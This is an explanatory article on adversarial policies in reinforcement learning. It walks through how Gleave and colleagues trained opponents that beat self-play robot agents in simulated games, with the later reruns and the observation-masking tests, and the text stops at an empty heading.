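# Adversarial policies against reinforcement learning agents in simulated competitive games

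## What are these games, and what does the attacker control?

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to defeat one particular agent. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The best-known examples come from two-player games in a physics simulator. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, ran the founding experiments at the University of California, Berkeley. They took simulated robots that could already take penalty kicks, run past a blocker or wrestle, and trained new opponents against them. Some of these opponents won most of their matches without ever standing up. How much we can infer about the robots from these wins depends on what the games reward and how much freedom the attacker has.

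### Policies, games and equilibria

The usual formal setting for a single agent is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function that returns a number for each transition, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected sum of discounted rewards.

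In the robot games, the policy is a neural network and an action is a list of motor commands. The network outputs a probability distribution over these lists and the agent samples one, so the same situation can produce slightly different movements. The agent receives only part of the state, called its observation.

A Markov game adds more players. Gleave and colleagues write the two-player version as

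$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_v), T, (R_\alpha, R_v)),$$

where $\alpha$ stands for the adversary and $v$ for the victim, the trained agent under attack. Each player has its own actions and its own reward, but the transition function $T$ takes both players' actions at once, so neither controls what happens next. In a zero-sum game whatever one player gains the other loses.

With two players, how well a policy does depends on the opponent, so there is no longer a best policy in the ordinary sense. A best response to a policy is an opposing policy that does as well against it as any policy can. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same expected result, called the value of the game, and a player who follows an equilibrium policy can expect at least that value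 against any opponent.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this guarantee. For a single player with policy $\pi$, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the shortfall as

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi)),$$

where $v^*$ is the value of the game to that player, $b(\pi)$ is a best response, and $v(\pi, b(\pi))$ is what the policy earns against it. Averaged over both players, the shortfall is zero at a Nash equilibrium and nowhere else.

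Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a large game, because finding an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree, and two-player no-limit poker alone has around $10^{160}$ decision points. Researchers can instead train an opponent and count its wins. This gives a lower bound, since the true best response would do at least as well. Gleave and colleagues offer their attack as a test of this kind. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same maximum exploitability as a program that always resigns, although the first is the better player. They suggest also looking at how much training it takes to find the winning opponent.

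*Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) also defines a weaker condition, the local Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by moving to another choice within some neighbourhood of its current one. For neural networks, this neighbourhood can be thought of as small changes to the weights. A robot blocker might be unable to improve through any small adjustment to how it runs and raises its arms, yet do far better if it stopped running altogether. Only a global equilibrium rules that out, and training in small steps has no built-in way to distinguish a local equilibrium from a global one.

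### Self-play

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which an agent plays against copies or past versions of itself. Self-play is appealing mainly because the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so no one has to design a series of progressively harder exercises.

Self-play may not end at an equilibrium. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), states that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players have all the information. Where some information is hidden, as in poker, the players can instead cycle through strategies and finish with policies that are easy to exploit. The robot games are like poker in this respect, since both robots move at the same moment and neither observes the complete state. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement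 learning* (Gleave, 2020) explains that an opponent could not exploit a policy at equilibrium, so the interesting victims are those trained by self-play, which people use to approximate an equilibrium and which had already produced agents able to beat champions at Go.

### The four games

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, built the games for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). They used MuJoCo, a simulator that computes how jointed bodies move under forces. The games use two types of body. The humanoid has 23 degrees of freedom and 17 motorised joints. The four-legged "ant" has 12 degrees of freedom and 8 motorised joints, and is much harder to knock over.

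Gleave and colleagues attacked agents in the four settings below. They left out the game Run to Goal because its setup differs from that of You Shall Not Pass only in the winning condition.

| Game | Players | How each side wins | Victims attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | Humanoid kicker and goalie | The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalie wins, provided it stays within 3 units of the goal. | 3 |
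| You Shall Not Pass | Humanoid runner and blocker | The runner wins if it reaches the finish line. Otherwise the blocker wins. | 1 |
| Sumo Humans | Two humanoid wrestlers | A wrestler wins by still standing after the other has fallen. | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | Two ant wrestlers | As in Sumo Humans. | 4 |

In the two asymmetric games, the victim is the kicker or the runner, and the attacker plays the goalie or the blocker. A goalie wins if the kicker never kicks, so the attacker only needs to make the victim malfunction, whereas an attacking kicker would have to disrupt the goalie and then still score. Gleave said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2020) that the team tried both roles early on and focused on the goalie because attacking from that role worked better.

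The rules in the table differ a little from those under which the victims trained. Bansal and colleagues usually gave 1,000 points for a win and deducted 1,000 for a loss. In You Shall Not Pass, however, a blocker that stopped the runner got its 1,000 points only if it was still standing at the end, while the runner lost 1,000 either way. A successful goalie earned 500 extra for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing. A draw in Sumo cost both wrestlers 1,000. So the original scoring was not strictly zero-sum, and it gave blockers and goalies a reason to stay upright. Gleave and colleagues removed that reason by rewarding their adversaries only for winning. The victims must still have met many opponents that fell over during training, because untrained humanoids cannot stand, but they probably met few that did well from the ground.

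Gleave and colleagues also changed the rules of Sumo. Originally, a wrestler that fell before its opponent had touched it got a draw. The new rule counts such a fall as a loss, so the opponent can win without any contact.

Each robot receives a list of numbers from the simulator rather than camera images. The list includes its own joint angles and velocities, the contact forces on its body, and the other robot's relative position and joint angles. Humanoids also receive some measurements of their own mass, speed and motor force. The Sumo agents receive the orientation of the torso, the distance of both wrestlers from the edge of the ring and the time left, while the players in Kick and Defend receive the position of the ball relative to themselves, the goal and the posts. An opponent that never touches the victim or the ball can therefore influence the victim only through the numbers that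 describe where the opponent's body is, of which Gleave and colleagues count 24 in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants.

Bansal and colleagues trained the victims in pairs for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps, each agent against randomly chosen earlier versions of its opponent. They had first tried always using the newest opponent, but one side pulled ahead early and the other never caught up. Since a humanoid that cannot walk will almost never score by accident, they began by rewarding agents at every step for simple things such as standing and moving forward. They phased out this reward over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of a typical run, after which only the result of the match counted. The agents for Sumo and for Kick and Defend have recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one timestep to the next, but the You Shall Not Pass agents do not.

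Bansal and colleagues had already noticed that very long training produced players that did well against familiar opponents but did not generalise to opponents from a run with a different random seed. They proposed training several policies together in a pool as a remedy. Gleave and colleagues point out, however, that the agents they attacked do beat a range of opponents. These policies were state of the art in 2019, though Gleave told Filan that they were decent at kicking, not superhuman.

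Researchers still use these games, although the agents are no longer considered state of the art. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks in three of them, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses the original released agents to test a defence against hidden triggers.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do and what the attacker knows. In the threat model of Gleave and colleagues, the attacker controls only the opponent's body. The attacker can play against the victim without limit and learn from its actions, but has no access to the weights or activations of its network. Other attacks assume more access. The victim's policy is frozen, so it does not adapt to the attacker.

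The assumption that the victim is frozen helps the attacker most. Gleave and colleagues defend it by pointing to safety-critical systems, where engineers normally validate a model and then stop changing it because they fear retraining will introduce new faults. In the interview with Filan, Gleave expressed some sympathy for the victim, saying that if somebody could wipe his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably eventually find a move that reliably made him do something incredibly stupid.

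The simulator's physics and the game's rules limit what the attacker can do. Limbs cannot pass through one another, joints bend only so far, and a goalie that leaves its area loses. The victim receives only natural observations, which come from events in the simulated world rather than from tampering with its input.

Most earlier attacks on such agents did tamper with the input. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, worked with four Atari video games, among them Pong and Space Invaders, in which the policy receives images of the screen. Their attacker sits between the game and the policy and alters each image before the policy receives it. To choose the alteration, the attacker computes the gradient of a loss $J$, which measures how far the policy departs from its own preferred action, with respect to every pixel $x$. The attacker then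 nudges each pixel by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases that loss:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is its output over actions. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 was in many cases enough to cut an agent's score by half or more, even though a change this small disappears when the image is stored in the ordinary 8-bit format. In another version, the attacker changes only a few pixels but changes them a lot, which in Pong amounted to painting in a fake ball. Attackers without the victim's weights could compute the change on a separately trained policy for the same game, and this often still lowered the victim's score, though by less.

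To exploit this weakness, an attacker has to get into the channel between the sensor and the policy. Gleave objects that someone with that much control over a robot has much easier ways of breaking it. In his examples of the more usual situation, another driver can affect what a car's camera records but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader can send orders that appear in a rival's data feed but cannot change anyone else's orders.

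An adversarial policy has different constraints from the attack by Huang and colleagues and is not simply a weaker version of it. Huang and colleagues limit how much the victim's observations may change, but the change can be physically meaningless. Gleave and colleagues require the change to be physically possible and don't limit its size, so an adversary can take any posture its joints allow, however unlike those of a regular opponent (one trained through ordinary self-play rather than against this victim).

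### From a game to a single-agent problem

Because the victim is frozen, the attacker does not really face a game at all. From the attacker's side the victim is part of the scenery, a complicated object that reacts to things in a fixed way, like a ball or a door. The two-player game $M$ reduces to a Markov decision process

$$M_\alpha = (S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$$

with the victim inside it. Gleave and colleagues write the new transition and reward functions as

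$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_v, s'),$$

with the victim's action drawn from its own policy, $a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$. At each step, then, the adversary chooses a movement, the victim's network produces one as well, the simulator advances both bodies, and the adversary receives the next state and any reward. The attacker looks for the policy $\pi_\alpha$ with the largest expected sum of discounted reward. That policy is by definition a best response to the victim.

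Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, write the same reduction with the victim's randomness averaged out. In the notation used here,

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_v).$$

The probability of reaching $s'$ is an average over the victim's possible actions, weighted by how likely the victim is to take each one. (For continuous motor commands, the sum becomes an integral.) The attacker has to learn by playing because $T_\alpha$ depends on the victim's policy $\pi_v$, which the attacker does not know under this threat model. Even an attacker who knew the simulator perfectly, and therefore knew $T$, could not write down $T_\alpha$ without $\pi_v$.

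A victim with a recurrent network acts on its memory as well as on the present situation, so strictly that memory belongs in the state of the reduced problem. The adversary cannot observe it. The reduction still holds, but for most of these victims the attacker is solving a partially observable problem.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the whole construction on a small scale. Suppose the victim is a fixed player who throws rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 30 per cent, and that a win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie pays nothing. The attacker has three options:

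- Rock beats scissors (0.3) and loses to paper (0.3), for an expected gain of 0.
- Paper beats rock (0.4) and loses to scissors (0.3), for an expected gain of 0.1.
- Scissors beats paper (0.3) and loses to rock (0.4), for an expected loss of 0.1.

The best response is to throw paper every time, which earns 0.1 per round. The value of the game is 0, so the victim's shortfall is $0 - (-0.1) = 0.1$. A player who threw each shape a third of the time would have a shortfall of 0, and no opponent could gain anything.

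An attacker who does not know the percentages has to find this out by playing. Each round of paper scores 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.83, so it takes roughly 280 rounds before an average gain of 0.1 is two standard errors above zero. Unlimited play against the victim therefore matters. It also matters that the victim is frozen, because a victim that noticed the run of paper would switch to scissors and win every round. Always playing paper is a bad strategy in general, but it is a best response to this one player, which is all the definition requires.

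### How the attacker trains the opponent

A humanoid has too many possible movements to list them as above, so the attacker uses a general learning algorithm. Gleave and colleagues chose proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Bansal and colleagues had also used to train the victims. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to improve a policy in steps that are not too large.

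PPO alternates between collecting experience and updating the policy. The current policy first plays for a while, and the algorithm records the states, actions and rewards. A second network, the value function, predicts how much reward should follow from each state. The algorithm compares this prediction with the reward that did follow to estimate each action's advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than expected. PPO then adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because the estimates come from a limited batch of play under the old policy, a large update can make a working policy much worse.

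Schulman and colleagues guard against this with a clipped objective. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the new policy gives to a recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Each recorded action then contributes

$$\begin{cases} \min(\rho,\ 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t & \text{if the advantage is positive,} \\ \max(\rho,\ 1-\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t & \text{if it is negative,} \end{cases}$$

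and PPO looks for the weights that make the average contribution over the batch as large as possible. The constant $\epsilon$, which has nothing to do with the pixel change above, is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave some action a probability of 0.10 and the action turned out well. The objective rises as the new policy lifts that probability to 0.12, and beyond that it stays flat, so there is no incentive to go further. For an action that turned out badly the incentive stops at 0.08. Updates that go the wrong way get no such relief: if the new policy has made a bad action more likely, $\rho$ is above 1, nothing caps it, and the full penalty applies. In tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any clipping or penalty.

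The failures of these victims are better evidence about self-play as people practised it in 2017 than about the best that self-play can do. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) describes recent findings that PPO in self-play can match or beat specialised game-solving algorithms if it includes a term that pulls the policy towards a reference policy. A common choice is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Bansal and colleagues trained the victims without one. However, Maidment and colleagues measured exploitability only in games small enough to compute it exactly, such as a three-card form of poker, so their results don't show how a humanoid trained with such a term would have fared.

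Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary with a standard form of PPO. The adversary starts from random weights and gets a reward only at the end of each match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Eight copies of the simulator running in parallel supply batches of 16,384 timesteps, and the algorithm makes four passes over each batch. Training takes about eight hours on four processor cores and stops after 20 million timesteps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victim.

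## Can an opponent win without playing the game well?

Gleave did not expect the attack to work. An adversary that starts from random weights cannot stand at first, and it learns only at the end of each match whether it has won. Its opponent already plays well, and the adversary gets no easier exercises to prepare for it. In the interview with Filan, Gleave credited his collaborator Michael Dennis with being stubborn enough to keep trying. The resulting adversaries beat most of their victims, and *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the experiment with introducing adversarial policies.

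Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, only 1.5 to 2.9 per cent as many as its victim. That counts a single run, but Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim, each from a different random seed, and reported the best one. The five runs total 100 million timesteps, or 7 to 15 per cent of the victim's own training. They also tried 100 random combinations of settings for the learning algorithm on two of the games, Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans. Still, Gleave told Filan that anyone could run these experiments on a desktop computer in under 24 hours.

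### What the adversaries do

In You Shall Not Pass, the regular blocker stays on its feet, follows the runner and moves into its path. It stops the runner in 47 per cent of matches. The adversary drops to the ground at the start and stays there in a contorted position, never touching the runner. The runner falls over anyway, and the adversary wins 86 per cent of matches.

*Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Settings*, a walkthrough by Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, describes videos of these matches in more detail. The adversarial blocker curls into a ball, and the runner often stumbles and falls on its way past. In Kick and Defend, a regular goalie paces from side to side to mirror the kicker, while the adversarial goalie falls down and flails its limbs. The kicker hesitates, and it may run out of time, fall on the way to the ball,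 or reach the ball and miss it. Gleave and colleagues report that this goalie wins 93 per cent of matches against the median of the three kickers, compared with 80 per cent for a regular goalie. The median kicker is the one against which the adversary's advantage over a regular goalie is neither the largest nor the smallest.

An adversary in Sumo Humans cannot use the same trick, because a wrestler that falls over loses at once. Regular wrestlers get low, set their legs wide and approach each other slowly with their arms out in front. The adversary instead kneels in the centre of the ring, which evidently does not count as falling. In the videos that Weights & Biases describes, the adversary leans back and throws its arms to the sides or behind it, and the victim often topples backwards or out of the ring.

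How well kneeling works depends heavily on the victim. Victim 1 falls over in 88 per cent of matches while trying to tackle the kneeling adversary. The adversary wins only 62 per cent of matches against victim 2 and 45 per cent against victim 3, and a regular opponent does better against both.

The change to the Sumo rules matters for these figures. If a fall without contact had still counted as a draw, training would have discouraged this way of winning, because the adversary's reward for a draw was negative. The change is less unfair to the victims than it may look, because their own training had penalized a draw as much as a loss.

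Kneeling is also a less convincing example of winning without playing than lying on the ground. A wrestler has to stay up longer than its opponent, and a low, stable posture helps with that whatever the opponent observes. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, trained adversaries with a different algorithm and also saw them kneel in this game. They suggest that a kneeling wrestler may be harder to knock down. That explanation doesn't apply to a blocker curled up on the ground, since the runner can go around it.

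Gleave and colleagues report that in Sumo Ants their adversaries did poorly against the four-legged victims and won less often than regular opponents. They suspect this is because an ant's body gives the attacker fewer numbers to manipulate in the victim's observation. But Gleave conceded to Filan that an ant is also much harder to topple.

### What counts as a good win rate?

An opponent's win rate also depends on how often the victim fails on its own. Gleave and colleagues therefore tested three other kinds of opponent against each victim. The first sends random commands to its motors. The second applies no force, so a humanoid body crumples. The third kind is the regular opponents that Bansal and colleagues had released for the game. Gleave and colleagues tested all of these and compared the adversary with whichever did best against that victim. This comparison is demanding because a victim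 can have several regular opponents, as in Sumo Ants, and the adversary has to outdo the best of them. Each pairing played 1,000 matches.

| Game and victim | Adversary wins | Regular opponent wins | Random or inactive opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass, the only runner | 86% | 47% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend, median kicker | 93% | 80% | 30–50% across the kickers |
| Sumo Humans, victim 2 | 62% | 71% | under 1% |

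You Shall Not Pass gives the clearest result. The runner reaches the finish line in more than 99 per cent of matches when its opponent lies limp or thrashes at random, so it runs competently and does not fall just because something is lying in front of it. To a human viewer the adversary looks much like the random opponent, yet it wins at least 86 times as often. The particular way it lies there must matter, and it learned this by training against this runner.

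Kick and Defend is weaker evidence than the adversary's 93 per cent win rate suggests. The kickers fail to score in 30 to 50 per cent of matches even when the goalie is useless. The median kicker scores in about 20 per cent of matches against a regular goalie and about 7 per cent against the adversary. The adversary's advantage over a regular goalie is therefore 13 percentage points, a third of the 39 points in You Shall Not Pass. Weights & Biases remarks that the attack seems more effective in Kick and Defend, and its raw win rate is higher there, but its advantage over a regular or an inactive opponent is larger in You Shall Not Pass.

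These comparisons also show that, in most of these games, an unfamiliar opponent is not enough by itself to make a victim fail.

### How reliable is the 86 per cent?

Chance in the matches adds little uncertainty to the win rate. If the true rate were 86 per cent, the rate measured over 1,000 matches would fall within about two points of it 95 times out of 100. Training runs vary much more, because reinforcement learning can give very different results when the same program starts from different random numbers. The 86 per cent comes from the best of five runs. Gleave and colleagues say so, and their training curves show the median run and the range from worst to best, but people who quote the figure usually don't mention that it comes from the best run.

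Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the attack on the same runner with the same settings, averaging the results of eight runs from different starting conditions. The average win rate levelled off just above 50 per cent, barely better than the 47 per cent that Gleave and colleagues measured for the regular blocker.

In a footnote, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of "initial states", by which they seem to mean the random starting conditions of each training run. They cite earlier researchers who found that deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to these conditions and therefore recommended reporting statistics over several runs. In the main text, they explain the low average by noting that PPO is a general-purpose algorithm and nothing in it directs the adversary towards the victim's weaknesses.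 They conclude that the original attack poses only a minimal risk, and they propose a stronger one that uses a model of the victim.

Their footnote is a conjecture that they did not test separately. If the win rates of individual runs followed a bell curve, the best of five would on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Selection alone would then raise the win rate from 50 to 86 per cent only if the standard deviation were about 31 points, which is very wide for a bell curve. Such a spread is less surprising if the runs fall into two groups, those where the adversary finds a posture that topples the runner and those where it never does. Small differences in software or set-up could also account for part of the gap.

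Later reruns came out closer to the figure of Wu and colleagues than to the original. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) obtained 59 per cent in You Shall Not Pass. Bui and colleagues reran the attack in all four games, with 1,000 matches for each result:

| Game | Regular opponent: wins | Regular opponent: wins and draws | Rerun adversary: wins | Rerun adversary: wins and draws |
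|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 29% | 48% | 49% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 38% | 56% | 56% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 7% | 22% | 61% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 56% | 10% | 41% |

We can't compare these percentages directly with those from 2019. The regular goalie wins 28 per cent of games here but won 80 per cent in the original experiment, where even a lifeless goalie won at least 30 per cent. Bui and colleagues say they used the original settings, but the set-up must have differed somehow, perhaps in which of the released agents they paired.

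The Sumo results differ for a more obvious reason. Bui and colleagues explain that a victim can easily get a draw by dropping to the ground before it touches its opponent. Gleave and colleagues had changed the rule so that such a fall counts as a win for the adversary. In the rerun of Sumo Humans, the adversary drew 39 per cent of its matches, and at least some of those would presumably have counted as wins in the original experiment.

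The rerun and the original agree more closely on which opponent does better than on the exact percentages. In both, the adversary does better than the regular opponent in You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, and worse in Sumo Ants. Its lead in You Shall Not Pass is 18 percentage points in the rerun and 39 in the original.

All three reruns come from researchers who were proposing a stronger attack and needed something to compare it with. People generally put more effort into tuning their own method than the one they hope to beat, though I would not read bad faith into this.

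The 2023 work that measured 59 per cent also tested its own improved attack, which won 83.91 per cent of matches in You Shall Not Pass. This is the strongest sign that the 86 per cent figure was not a fluke, because it shows that a suitably trained blocker can beat the runner about that often.

The reruns do undermine the word "reliably", which Gleave and colleagues use to describe their attack. A single training run may well produce an adversary no better than a regular opponent. For an attacker, this mostly means training more adversaries. If half of all runs found a strong strategy, at least one run in a batch of five would succeed 97 per cent of the time, and if only a quarter did, 76 per cent of the time. An attacker who can play the frozen victim without limit can test all five adversaries and keep the best. The best of several runs is therefore a fair measure of what such an attacker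 can achieve, although the average is better for comparing two training algorithms.

Even the average training run produces an opponent that wins half its matches against this runner, at least 50 times as often as a random or inactive opponent does.

### What the wins show about self-play

One blocker that stops the released runner 86 per cent of the time is enough to show that the runner and the regular blocker are not at a Nash equilibrium, however many failed training runs came before it. At an equilibrium, no blocker could stop this runner more often than the regular one does, which is 47 per cent of the time.

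The same figures give a lower bound on exploitability. Let $u(x, y)$ be the probability that runner $x$ gets past blocker $y$, and let $v^*$ be that probability when both sides play an equilibrium. Write $r$ for the released runner, $o$ for the regular blocker and $a$ for the adversary. The runner's shortfall is then $v^* - \min_y u(r, y)$, and the regular blocker's is $\max_x u(x, o) - v^*$. Nobody knows $v^*$ for this game, but it cancels when we add the two:

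$$\delta(r) + \delta(o) = \max_x u(x, o) - \min_y u(r, y) \ \geq\ u(r, o) - u(r, a) = 0.53 - 0.14 = 0.39.$$

The inequality holds because the best runner against $o$ does at least as well as $r$, and the worst blocker for $r$ is at least as bad for $r$ as $a$ is. That averages about 0.2 per player, compared with zero for an equilibrium pair.

We cannot tell from this sum how much of the shortfall belongs to the runner. You Shall Not Pass could favour blockers so strongly that even a perfect runner would usually lose, in which case the regular blocker would be the weak player. Sumo avoids this problem because both wrestlers have the same body and the same task, so at equilibrium each should win half the time, counting a draw as half a win. Victim 1 loses 88 per cent of its matches against the kneeling adversary, so its own shortfall is at least 0.38.

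The regular opponent wins 71 per cent of matches against victim 2 and the adversary wins 62 per cent, so the regular opponent gives the better lower bound on the victim's shortfall, 0.21 rather than 0.12. Any opponent can supply a lower bound, whether or not its behaviour looks absurd. The adversary's 45 per cent win rate against victim 3 does not establish a shortfall on its own.

Gleave and colleagues' equilibrium argument applies to the game they scored, in which only winning counts, and they do not dwell on how this differs from the game the agents trained on. In training, a blocker earned nothing for stopping the runner from the ground, so the adversary's strategy would not have been an improvement for it. The released pair could in theory have been at equilibrium in the original game but far from it in the win-or-lose version. This difference does not excuse the runner's weakness, because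 the runner received the same penalty whether or not the blocker was standing. But it suggests one reason self-play left the weakness in place, since the runner's training partner had little to gain from exploiting it.

Another reason, according to Gleave, is that self-play settled into a local equilibrium. To test this, he and his colleagues started their attack from a regular opponent, which already won many of its matches, instead of from random weights. They continued to train it against the frozen victim with the win-or-lose reward, but Gleave told Filan that it did not improve. Small changes to a competent opponent apparently didn't help, while an adversary that started with no skill found something better. The test is suggestive but not conclusive, because PPO may explore less when it starts from a policy that is already trained.

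The length of training against one opponent probably matters as well. In ordinary self-play, as Gleave described it, an agent might train for about 100,000 timesteps before its opponent changes too, so it takes only a small step towards a better response. The adversary trains for 20 million timesteps against one victim that never changes, which brings it much closer to a best response. He also thinks an agent copied from its opponent is likely to share that opponent's blind spots, while one that starts from random weights doesn't inherit them.

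Adversarial policies can also beat strong agents, but this was still an open question in 2020, when Gleave and his colleagues had not yet attacked a system of champion strength. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported such an attack. One of its adversaries won more than 99 per cent of games against a leading Go program playing without search.

The shortfalls measured for the robots are probably too low. Gleave suspects that other adversarial policies exist which this procedure cannot find, because most of what an untrained adversary tries against a capable victim loses and so gives it nothing to learn from. Testing by hand would be unlikely to find them either. Gleave points out that these adversaries do not look challenging to a human, so an engineer choosing difficult opponents for the runner would have had little reason to include one that lies on the ground.

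## What happens when the victim cannot see its opponent?

An adversary that wins from the ground could be misleading the victim, so that the victim's network chooses bad movements in response to the adversary's posture. It could also be physically hindering the victim by tripping it or lying in its way. In the videos of You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never touches the runner, which suggests that it is misleading the runner. Gleave and colleagues tested this by hiding the adversary from the victim and running the matches again.

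### The masking test

At every timestep, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in the victim's observation with fixed values from a typical starting position. The masked victim could still observe its own body's position, velocity and contact forces. It played against the same adversary that had beaten the normal victim, and neither player received further training.

Masking does not change the physics of the game. A masked runner can still trip over an outstretched leg and sense the contact. If the adversary wins by physically blocking the runner, the masked runner should fall about as often as the unmasked one, but if the adversary wins by misleading the runner, masking should remove most of its wins.

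| Blocker in You Shall Not Pass | Wins against normal runner | Wins against masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |
| Regular opponent | 47% | 78% |

The adversary almost never wins against a victim that cannot see it. It stops a masked runner about as rarely as a limp body stops a normal one, which is in under 1 per cent of matches.

Masking does not make the runner better in general. Against the regular blocker, the runner's success rate drops from 53 to 22 per cent when it cannot see its opponent. This blocker chases the runner and moves into its path, so the runner needs to know where it is.

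### The same test in five games

Gleave and colleagues report a similar but less clear pattern in their other games. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in all four robot games and in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player gathers resources and builds an army. They set the hidden numbers to zero instead of to values for a starting position. They tested two adversaries per game, one trained with the original attack and one with their own, which also rewards the adversary for reducing the victim's reward.

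The table gives the victim's results as percentages, before and after masking.

| Game | Original attack: victim wins | Original attack: wins and draws | Guo and colleagues' attack: victim wins | Guo and colleagues' attack: wins and draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 45 → 97 | 45 → 97 | 14 → 94 | 14 → 94 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48 → 97 | 48 → 97 | 26 → 98 | 26 → 98 |
| Sumo Humans | 34 → 12 | 65 → 68 | 22 → 25 | 53 → 67 |
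| Sumo Ants | 57 → 37 | 91 → 95 | 15 → 13 | 86 → 87 |
| StarCraft II | 18 → 65 | 64 → 98 | 1 → 4 | 2 → 24 |

In Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, masking restores the victim's performance almost completely against both adversaries. This is good support for the original finding because the adversaries were trained separately and the mask used a different fixed value.

Masking the opponent from the victim's observations hardly changes how often the victim loses in Sumo Ants. In that game, Guo and colleagues' adversary throws itself to the ground to force a draw under the rules, which works whatever the victim observes.

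The results for the original attack in the two Sumo games are odder. Guo and colleagues write that masking raises the adversary's winning rate, but in their figures for Sumo Humans that rate is 35 per cent before masking and 32 per cent after. The victim's own winning rate falls, because many of its wins turn into draws. They leave the cause to future work. A likely cause is that a wrestler has trouble pushing over an opponent it cannot locate.

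Masking is a poor test in Sumo because a wrestler needs to know where its opponent is, whereas a runner or a kicker can do its job without that information, provided the opponent does nothing useful. The kneeling adversary may well win partly because kneeling is stable, as Bui and colleagues suggested. Masked wrestlers still lose a third of matches, which would fit that explanation, but they might also lose because they cannot see their opponents. Matches between masked wrestlers and regular opponents would help to separate these explanations, but Guo and colleagues' comparison does not include them.

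A similar problem arises in StarCraft II, where a masked victim avoids defeat in 98 per cent of games against the original attack but still loses 76 per cent against the stronger one. Guo and colleagues suggest that their adversary may win by playing better rather than by misleading the victim. That is plausible, but a player with no information about the enemy's army should lose to most competent opponents. The results show more clearly that the original adversary rarely beats even a blind player.

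### Does masking change anything else?

Masking the victim's view of its opponent removes every reaction to the opponent, including useful ones such as dodging. In You Shall Not Pass, masking makes the runner do worse against the regular blocker but far better against the adversary. The runner's reactions to the adversary must therefore do it more harm than good.

Masking also gives the network a strange input, because the values for the opponent stay fixed throughout the match while the runner's own position changes. This does not happen in a real match against a moving opponent, so the masked runner is off-distribution, meaning that its situation is unlike those it met in training. Yet it reaches the finish line 99 per cent of the time. Setting the opponent's values to zero works about as well as setting them to a typical starting position, so the result does not seem to depend on a lucky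 choice of constant. The runner therefore tolerates some very unnatural inputs, although it fails on a natural one that an attacker has optimised.

Masking shows that the adversary wins through the victim's observations, but it cannot distinguish a bluff from a malfunction. If a goalie leaned left to draw the shot and then dived right, the feint would also fail against a kicker that could not see it, and nobody would call a kicker defective for falling for it. The evidence for a malfunction is that the runner falls over with nobody touching it, which is not a sensible response to any bluff.

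### A cycle instead of a ranking

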